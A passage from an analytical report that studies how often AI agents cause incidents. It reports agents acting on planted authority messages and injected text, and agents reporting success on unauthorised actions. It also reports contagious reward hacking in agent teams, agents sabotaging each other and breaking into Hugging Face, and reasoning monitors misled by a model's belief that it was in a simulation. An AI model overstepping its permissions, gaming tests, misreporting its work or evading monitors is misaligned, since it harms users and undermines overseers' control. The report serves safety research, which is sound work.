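The link between capability and exposure holds beyond this pair. The correlation between a model's success in clean worlds and how often it read the planted text was 0.97 for authority and 0.95 for both injection and boundary. How models responded after reading the text followed no such common pattern. The next table averages Lia and Dipta's results for the eight models that did worst in the clean worlds and the eight that did best.

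| Planted text | Models | Read it | Acted on it, all runs | Acted on it once read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Weaker eight | 61% | 33% | 49% |
| Authority | Stronger eight | 94% | 41% | 43% |
| Injection | Weaker eight | 45% | 12% | 27% |
| Injection | Stronger eight | 67% | 8% | 12% |
| Boundary | Weaker eight | 41% | 12% | 22% |
| Boundary | Stronger eight | 89% | 24% | 26% |

The stronger models were slightly less likely to comply with authority messages after reading them, but they read so many more that they complied more often overall. Their exposure to boundary requests more than doubled and their response rate rose slightly, so the overall rate doubled. They also saw more injected text, but they were less than half as likely to follow it, so they followed it less often overall.

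In the failed write hazard, the error always goes to the agent that made the call, so exposure cannot vary. The agent should check whether the action went through before trying again. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in one run after an error on a $200 payment, but in another run of the same task it sent the money twice. In runs with all four hazards, the weaker eight models mishandled the error 62% of the time and the stronger eight 36%. Better models are clearly more careful about some things, so propensity does not always stay constant as capability rises.

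The agents showed little sign of being more careful when more was at stake. Across the 16 models, agents did what the authority message asked in 44.8% of runs when this meant moving money or sending credentials, and in 45.9% when the effect was reversible. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that agents overstepped about as often when the result was directly harmful as when it was not. A user would also have had little warning. In 53% of runs where the authority message was the only hazard and the agent read it, the agent acted on it and reported success. The agent stopped and said that it had not finished in fewer than 2% of these runs.

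Lia and Dipta do not establish why stronger models read more. These models may more reliably follow an instruction to check messages, or they may look through more of an inbox. Fewer than 1% of runs reached the 70-step limit, so running out of steps does not explain why weaker models read less. Greater capability can also create opportunities for harmful action by making a model more persistent, as with OpenAI's long-running model.

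More thorough reading can increase exposure to hazards by only a limited amount. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 already read the authority message in at least 95% of runs, so reading more thoroughly would hardly raise that share. The best models see injected text in about 70% of runs, so that exposure could still grow by a factor of 1.4. After that, opportunities for harmful action grow only if there are more tasks or each task contains more hazards.

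### An instruction to read the messages

BACKDROP's exposure figures depend on a sentence that Lia and Dipta added to 195 of the 206 scenarios behind the tasks, telling the agent to read the user's recent texts or emails before starting. They added it so that the agent would come across the hazards, and they used the same sentence in the clean worlds. Exposure therefore partly measures how well a model follows an instruction to read messages. Without that instruction, a capable agent might go straight to the password setting and never see Michael's email, and the correlation between exposure and capability could be much weaker.

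The sentence also makes the authority result harder to interpret. In the Venmo task, it says there may be emails about the request, so the user might well want the agent to take them into account. But the agents' general instructions say to do only what the user explicitly asks. The grading check by two language models can't resolve this, because the models were told that other people's requests don't count, even when the user said to read them.

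The agents were also told never to ask anyone for confirmation. Checking with the user is the obvious way to handle Michael's email, and Zhang and colleagues found less overstepping in runs where agents consulted the user. The 46% response rate may therefore be higher than it would be in products that let an agent ask.

BACKDROP does not measure how often hazards occur in real use. Every world with a text hazard contains exactly one copy of it, whereas a real inbox might hold no misleading requests for months and then several in a day. A forecaster could use the results to estimate what share of such requests an agent would find, but would need other data on how many there are. The models' response also depends on where the text appears. When injected text was in an email, the models failed 3.6% of the tasks they had previously completed, compared with 24.3% when it was in a text message.

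A forecaster also can't add up the hazards' separate effects to get their combined effect. Tested one at a time, the four hazards reduced the completion rate by a total of 67.3 percentage points, but together they reduced it by only 38.2, probably because they often caused the same tasks to fail. But up to 18.9% of the failures in the combined worlds didn't occur in any of the matching single-hazard runs.

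Lia and Dipta tried the method on ten tasks from another benchmark, AgentDojo. Three models each acted on the authority message in 24 to 34 of 40 runs and on injected text in 0 to 7. This suggests that agents are more likely to act on authority messages than on injected text outside AppWorld too. The experiment doesn't test whether exposure rises with capability, because the text was in a record that the task led the agent to read.

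### Newer models that see the hazard and resist it

GPT-6 Astra lost far less than the other strong models when all the hazards were present. Its completion rate fell 18 percentage points, from 90.8% to 72.5%, while the other seven lost between 41 and 65. Astra still read the authority message in 96% of runs, about as often as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but after reading it, Astra acted on it 20% of the time, compared with 57% for Sol. Astra's rate was also lower for injected text (1% against 17%) and boundary requests (13% against 39%). Astra ran each task only once, but with about 600 tasks the differences are much too large to be due to chance.

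Astra was also the only one of the eight stronger models that acted on authority messages in a smaller share of all runs than the average weaker model. The stronger models' rate of acting on these messages after reading them would have had to fall from 49% to about 32% to offset their extra exposure. Claude Fable 5.1's rate was still 37%, although it completed the most tasks in the clean worlds and almost never followed injected text.

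OpenAI also found a large difference between Sol and Astra in its own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to, for example, disclose private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, so their exposure was practically equal. Sol followed the posts' instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often Sol would do this in ordinary use.

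Other evidence on injected text also points to lower propensity in newer models. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an automated attacker and counted successes as a share of the attacks each model encountered, so the rate does not depend on exposure. Without extra safeguards, the rate was 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. It was zero for the later Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the true rate. On coding tasks, *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) found that the same injected text succeeded 12.2% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 0.6% against GPT-5.6.

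Greater capability does not automatically bring this improvement. In the same coding test, the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 67.0%. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models. The planted text was always in the model's view, so the results measure only how the models responded to it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and correlated only weakly with the models' scores on a hard science test (r = −0.31), a correlation that could easily be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

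A model that resists one kind of attack can also remain vulnerable to another. In *ANGLER* (2026), a test of web agents, the older GPT-4o engaged with planted pop-ups in 83.3% of cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 engaged with pop-ups and similar page content in at most 5.4%. But direct prompt injection succeeded against each of the newer models about a third of the time.

In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), coding agents controlled robot arms, and some of their instructions were harmful or came from planted text. No model refused. Between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe state, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Attacks that used only planted text succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, so resistance to such attacks measured on web pages and code may not carry over to robots.

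### How much growth better training can offset

The comparison between Sol and Astra suggests how much growth in opportunities one new model can offset. In OpenAI's tests in realistic workplace apps, the share of runs with a misaligned outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. This 5.5-fold drop would cancel about two and a half doublings of opportunities, or about eight months of growth in the invented example, where opportunities double every 3.4 months.

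The gain is smaller in normal use, where OpenAI by default gives the agent a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. With this policy, Sol's rate was already down to 8.0%, and Astra's was 3.0%. This 2.7-fold difference would offset about five months of the same growth.

OpenAI also simulated both models on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. These were ordinary tasks rather than traps, so the figure reflects both how often each model got into risky situations and what it did there. It is probably the best of the three estimates for a forecast, at least for coding inside one company, and it would offset a little under four months of growth. OpenAI cautions that models may recognise when they are being tested, so the improvement in actual use could be smaller.

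Once growth had cancelled such an improvement, the developer would need another of the same size. Use can also grow much faster. The Agentic AI Foundation reported a 98-fold rise in ChatGPT tool calls from January to August 2026. If the share of calls that are opportunities stayed the same, propensity would have had to fall by 99% to offset that rise.

Progress has also been uneven across hazards. Prompt injection is well known and has many benchmarks, and in BACKDROP the stronger models had become better at resisting it, by enough to outweigh their extra exposure. Lia and Dipta found no earlier benchmark that compared prompt injection with a plain request from a friend or colleague on the same tasks. All the strong models except Astra still acted on such plain requests more often than the average weaker model did.

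## Agents working in groups: experiments on teams and swarms

In BACKDROP, agents often followed a message from someone who had no authority over the task. When agents work in a group, many of the messages they read come from other agents, and a bad message can spread further because each reader may act on it and pass it on. Agents in a group can also copy one another, so the chance that one behaves badly can depend on what the others have just done. A forecast that assumes a fixed propensity ignores this.

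### More agents, handoffs and messages

Suppose the online shop replaces its single agent with a group in which one agent plans the work, several write code and another releases it. Ten agents that make 200 calls each have about as many opportunities for harmful action as one agent that makes 2,000. But they make those calls in a tenth of the time, so a person has less chance to step in.

Some hazards arise only when many agents act at once. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents shared a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. In one run they sent it 2.4 million job requests, each of which would have been harmless alone, and it accepted 117.

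A group also adds handoffs, where one agent passes work to another. The engineer might tell the planning agent to leave the live database alone, and the planning agent might ask a coding agent to rebuild the orders table without mentioning that restriction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents tend to assume requests from other agents have proper approval, so the coding agent may not check whether the rebuild is allowed. It recommends handoffs with required fields instead of free text, because an empty field shows that something is missing.

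*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured how often information gets lost between agents. In one setting, personal assistants for 4 to 16 people filled a shared food order or booking. One person always had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94–99% of runs, the other agents sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47–67%. The final order met the request in 56–68% of runs where the agent had it in view and 19–36% of runs where it didn't.

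A chain of k agents has k − 1 handoffs, so ten agents in a row have nine. If all the agents can talk to each other, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents and 190 for twenty.

The number of handoffs matters when the work has to pass through all of them. If each handoff has a 2% chance of dropping a limit and no later agent restores it, the limit has about an 83% chance of surviving the nine handoffs in a chain of ten agents. The number of pairs often matters less, because most pairs may never exchange a message. Ten agents that send 100 messages create 100 chances of a misunderstanding, whether the messages pass between 9 pairs of agents or all 45. But if every agent reads everything the others write, doubling the team from ten to twenty roughly quadruples the reading, and one bad message can reach 19 agents instead of 9.

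The number of agents in a team can be a misleading measure of how many are active. When Paliskara and colleagues had teams share a computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total.

### A cheat that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents copy each other's rule-breaking. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents (an agent that played several rounds is counted once per round) and fixed each design and its predictions in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the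 faulty test pass anyway, for example by hard-coding the answer the test expected.

Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record held only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when it showed a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted.

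In the first round, before there was any cheating to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives permission and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents a method. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem whose record was empty. Within the same conversation, 70% of them did so, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so a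 restart removed most of the effect.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid notes that in another study the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the difference may depend on the model version and the setting. Cheating on a programming test is much less serious than deleting a database, and these experiments can't show whether agents would copy a destructive action as readily.

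Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In every network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

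Copying does not explain all of this. In the first round, at most six of a network's 191 unplanted agents, or 3%, could have had the planted cheater as a neighbour, so most of the 11% who cheated had not seen another agent cheat. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that seeing honest teammates fail the test also led some agents to cheat. The choice of problem mattered even more. None of the 3,055 agents that worked on the networks' second problem cheated.

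### When one incident leads to another

The basic formula multiplies the number of opportunities by one average propensity. In Vaid's teams, that average depends on how many agents have already seen an accepted cheat. The rate is 94% for agents that have seen one and 4% for those that haven't, so the average is 13% if 10% of agents have seen one and 49% if half have, with the same model and instructions. A test of single agents would have predicted 7%.

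A simple contagion model shows what this can do to the total. It is an illustration, not a description of any real system. Suppose each incident causes R further incidents on average, each of those causes R more, and so on. If R is below 1:

> total incidents = initial incidents × (1 + R + R² + …) = initial incidents × 1/(1 − R)

Contagion doubles the total number of incidents when R is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and incidents continue until the agents run out of opportunities or someone intervenes.

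The number of connections between agents matters most through its effect on R, which depends on how many agents see each incident. If each agent that sees an incident has a 10% chance of causing another, an audience of four gives an R of 0.4 and multiplies the total number of incidents by 1.7. An audience of eight gives an R of 0.8 and multiplies the total by five. Doubling the audience from four to eight triples the total, even though each agent is no easier to influence.

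Vaid's networks suggest that R can vary widely between tasks. Without warnings, cheating on the first problem grew about 1.4-fold per round, which would put R above 1 if earlier cheats caused all the growth. On the second problem, the planted cheats caused no others.

Contagion also breaks the assumption that incidents are independent, which was used to calculate the chance of at least one. The invented company expected 0.96 incidents a month after its growth, which gave a 62% chance of at least one. If its agents start to copy each other, with R at 0.5, the expected number doubles to 1.92, and the formula for independent incidents would give an 85% chance. But the true chance is still 62% (ignoring the few copies that spill over into the next month), because agents can only copy an incident that has already happened. A company that counted only months with an incident would not notice that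 its incidents had doubled.

Agents that run on the same model can also fail in the same way without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 of them gave their copy of the code the same name. Just as many agents could choose the same dangerous shortcut. Using different models helps only partly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

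### Nobody in charge of safety

A team can also cause harm because no agent acts on a problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost within $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

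Teams chose less safe compromises than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which means missing 16 or 17 more patients in a test set with 28 sepsis cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for the two weakest models.

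The models ranked differently on a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a model will behave in a team from its results when working alone, or even from its team results on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency, long studied in people, to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. The coders kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to 4. The language model that recorded the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced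 what it recorded, although it had to support each entry with a quotation. For the recommender, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

A forecast can easily miss this kind of harm, because a count of dangerous tool calls wouldn't include a failure to run a test.

### One agent for each user

The agents in these teams had a common goal. Paliskara and colleagues instead studied agents that each served a different user and had to share something, across 77 scenarios and up to five models per setting. The settings included group orders, a computing budget, a clinic's full calendar and a queue for releasing software. The researchers compared these groups with a single coordinating agent that served everyone.

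Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the clinic setting, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if the agent moved another patient's. When patients' details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and found the other patient a new slot in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for the coordinator.

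These results mostly measure performance rather than harm, except for those on how agents interfered with each other's work. On the shared computing system, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. An agent with the system to itself has no opportunity to do this. The group as a whole usually did better in runs with such interference, so a test scored only on the overall result would have favoured it.

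Conflicting instructions can have worse effects. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every Claude model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other, for example by locking accounts and repeatedly shutting down each other's processes. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

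### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 took part in the attack. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on their shared message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

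OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns behind the break-in. One agent paused because it judged a step unauthorised, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead. Some agents refused to take part.

The 90% comes from a small, unusual selection of agents, so it does not estimate how often an ordinary agent would join an attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that they were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. The agents on the board also ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the model could be more than 100 times less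 likely to break into infrastructure in this test.

The case still shows why counting each agent's opportunities separately can miss some. The agents shared what they discovered, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. An action that no agent could take at the start became available to hundreds once one had found a way to do it.

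### Leads, coordinators and warnings

Groups can also be organised to reduce incidents. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues brought teams back to the safety level of single agents by combining two measures. They made one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. For the recommender, the combination brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. Either measure alone was less reliable. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

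Agents that check others' work can still keep bad work out of the finished product. Vaid's reviewer let through only one cheat in 172, but it did not stop other agents from copying the cheats they saw. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they saw had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In the contagion model, a warning lowers R.

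The right remedy depends on what went wrong. Adding a lead to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget improved results at every team size. But in the group orders, letting only a lead check out helped no more than rerunning the task. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages worked much better. With that block, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the task was just rerun.

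A coordinator also concentrates risk, because its mistakes reach every other agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of agents that plan, carry out and review work. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few earlier errors. Dividing permissions can limit the damage. If only one of the shop's ten agents has the password to the live database, the other nine cannot delete an order themselves. They can still ask the agent with the password to do it, so that agent must not treat their requests as approval.

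### How common agent groups are

According to the industry consultations behind *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, companies still rarely connected agents on purpose in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools that start helper agents to work on parts of a task. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that true multi-agent systems were "still in their infancy".

The use of multi-agent systems is growing quickly from this low level. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks' State of AI Agents 2026* reports that it grew by 327% in four months, based on data Databricks collected from more than 20,000 organisations. Only 19% of those organisations had deployed agents of any kind, and growth from such a small base is weak evidence of the rate to expect in later years.

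Agents can also end up in groups that nobody planned, because different people's agents work on the same documents, calendars and code. Paliskara and colleagues cite a projection that Claude Code alone will write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. They warn that agents in such shared workspaces may not have a team lead. Vaid's results suggest that these agents could still influence each other just by seeing each other's work.

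## Rising incident counts and what they measure

Recorded incidents have grown, as expected if opportunities for harmful action have grown as fast as the use of agents. But the count also rises when people search harder or become more willing to report what they find. In most of these records, "incident" includes failed attempts and misbehaviour that did little damage.

### 698 cases from public posts

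In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of misbehaving AI systems in posts on X. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's users or developers did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction, so many of their cases involve no secrecy.

The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded 94.6% of them as unrelated, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post with its screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to show a transcript or screenshot in which a scheming-related explanation was more plausible than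 an ordinary error. There were 895 such posts, and merging those about the same event left 698 incidents.

Incidents increased 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. They grew much faster than online complaints about AI in general. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter increased 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction increased 1.3-fold.

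Most of the evidence is modest. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only one scored 8. An agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of a widely used software library who had rejected its code. The scoring seems reasonably reliable. On 52 test posts, Opus 4.6 agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

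The midpoints of the first and last months are about four months apart, so incidents doubled roughly every seven and a half weeks. In Stein's data, monthly downloads of MCP tools grew at almost the same average pace between January 2025 and February 2026, which would produce a 4.7-fold rise in four months. Growth in use alone could therefore explain nearly all of the increase in incidents. The match may be a coincidence, because downloads are a rough measure of use and people who post about AI on X are not typical users.

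### The same faults with more at stake

Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that harm depends on what people entrust to agents as well as on how agents behave. They write that if agents get access to critical infrastructure and larger sums of money, "equivalent propensities will produce substantially more severe consequences". Most of the harm the researchers found was minor or easy to repair, which they attribute to agents working mainly with code and data that people can restore from backups.

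One exception involved an agent that controlled the reserves of a cryptocurrency project. A stranger asked it for 4 SOL, a small payment in another currency, and the agent sent 5.2% of the project's tokens, worth about $270,000. The token's price fell by 60%. If the agent had controlled only $500, the mistake could have cost at most $500.

When agents have access to more money, each error costs more, but the number of incidents does not rise. The argument holds whether or not the agents were scheming, since an agent that misunderstands an instruction can do as much damage as one that disobeys it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that ordinary errors may explain the more severe cases in their collection.

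The prediction could fail if safeguards improved or agents became more careful as the stakes rose. Neither the BACKDROP experiment nor Zhang and colleagues' tests found that agents were much more careful when an action could do more harm.

### Four parts of a rising count

The basic formula gives the number of incidents that happen. The number on record also depends on how many of them anyone notices and reports:

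> recorded incidents = volume of use × opportunities per task × propensity × share detected and reported

Each part can grow separately, and very different combinations produce the same total. This table gives three invented explanations for a 4.9-fold increase.

| | Volume of use | Opportunities per task | Propensity | Share detected and reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents behave the same | × 2.5 | × 1.3 | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 4.9 |
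| Agents behave worse | × 1.75 | × 1.4 | × 2 | × 1 | × 4.9 |
| Agents behave better | × 4.7 | × 1.3 | × 0.5 | × 1.6 | × 4.9 |

Readers can't tell from the last column alone whether agents have become twice or half as dangerous. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this, listing more capable models, wider use, changed reporting and changed propensity as possible causes of the increase. They say that estimating propensity would require the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. Several new agent products also came out during the five months they studied, including OpenClaw, which later deleted Summer Yue's emails.

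The 1.7-fold baseline partly controls for changes in reporting. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold increase that growth in posts on the subject does not explain. This adjustment could be too large, because a real increase in incidents would itself lead to more posts. It could also be too small, because coding agents log their actions, so a larger share of complaints may come with convincing evidence as people switch to them from chatbots. Neither baseline measures how much people use agents.

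### Crashes without miles

Regulators of self-driving cars already have this problem. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when people use monitoring data to compare the safety of different systems. The US federal road safety agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports help the agency notice problems, but they don't include how far each company's cars drove.

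Suppose one fleet has 20 crashes in 10 million miles and another has 5 crashes in 1 million. The first fleet has four times as many crashes but less than half the crash rate, 2 per million miles against 5. If the first fleet doubled its mileage and drove exactly as before, its crashes would double, and a newspaper could accurately report a record high even though the crash rate had not changed.

Crash rates per mile can still be hard to compare, because driving a mile on a quiet suburban road and driving one in a crowded city centre carry different risks. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with a benchmark for human drivers. They consider it stronger evidence than a bare count, but its conclusions still depend on how well the benchmark matches the places, roads and driving conditions. Reporting can also affect the counts,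 because some companies have better access to crash information than others and several reports may describe the same crash.

Agent incidents can be counted per task or per tool call, much as car crashes are counted per mile. But a thousand tasks in a sealed test environment give an agent far fewer opportunities to cause harm than a thousand tasks with production credentials. The best denominator for measuring an agent's propensity for harmful action is therefore the number of opportunities, which is also the hardest to count.

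### No top-level alerts in tens of millions of runs

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment. Its results are among the few published that count incidents across a large number of runs. IT Brief UK reports that over five months the system examined tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did during a run. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many because staff were deliberately testing the system.

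That is somewhere between one moderate alert per 10,000 runs and one per 100,000, depending on what "tens of millions" means. The rate of genuine misbehaviour must be lower, because the alert total includes the tests.

The absence of top-level alerts also sets an upper limit on their rate. A cautious reading of OpenAI's figure is 10 million runs. By the rule of three, no events in 10 million independent runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10 million. At that upper limit, a billion similar runs would produce about 300 events. A service that handled 10 million tasks a day would reach a billion in 100 days.

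The true number could be far below 300, or zero. But the limit of 300 assumes that the monitor misses nothing. If it detects only a fraction d of top-level events, the limit becomes:

> upper limit on the true rate ≈ 3 / (number of runs × d)

The limit rises to 600 in a billion runs if the monitor catches half of these events, and to 3,000 if it catches a tenth.

OpenAI's main evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is reassuring about misbehaviour that people notice but less informative about coherent scheming, because an agent that could hide its actions from the monitor might also be able to hide them from staff.

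Monitors can miss serious incidents even when the model conceals nothing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic checked whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They would have missed the most worrying one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which misled the monitor. Anthropic's separate live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

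The clean record also covers only the models and work that OpenAI monitored. Four months after OpenAI described its monitor, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, a very different task from everyday coding.

### Four incidents and three possible rates

Anthropic's search for such incidents shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. It had missed a group of tests that also had internet access, and a fourth incident was found among them in August.

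Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of one per 120 million transcripts. This was about 2,500 times lower than the earlier rate, even though Anthropic now knew of one more incident.

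Neither figure measures how the models behave when the opportunity arises. To estimate that, Anthropic simulated the situation Mythos 5 had faced, a hacking exercise it could not solve within its intended limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These models said they believed they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the percentages to the real world. Still, a rate of one in 120 million is compatible with a very high propensity for harmful action if the dangerous situation almost never occurs.

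The UK AI Security Institute encountered a similar situation more often. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

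UK AISI counted 19 such actions, but most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. A database could record the same events as one security incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. A chart that combined sources with different counting conventions could show a rise caused only by the change of unit.

The samples are small, but the number of runs is unusually clear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. If the runs were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5 under these conditions would probably be between 11% and 35%. They were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

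| Runs examined | Number of runs | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding | Tens of millions | About 1,000 moderate alerts | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Anthropic's first search | 141,000 | 3 break-ins | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 481 million | 4 break-ins | 1 in 120 million |
| UK exercise, all models | 122 | 10 runs with unauthorised actions | 1 in 12 |
| UK exercise, Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 runs with unauthorised actions | 1 in 5 |

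These rates differ mainly because the agents had different opportunities for harmful action and the searches had different targets. The rates don't show that the UK institute's agents were thousands of times more dangerous than OpenAI's.

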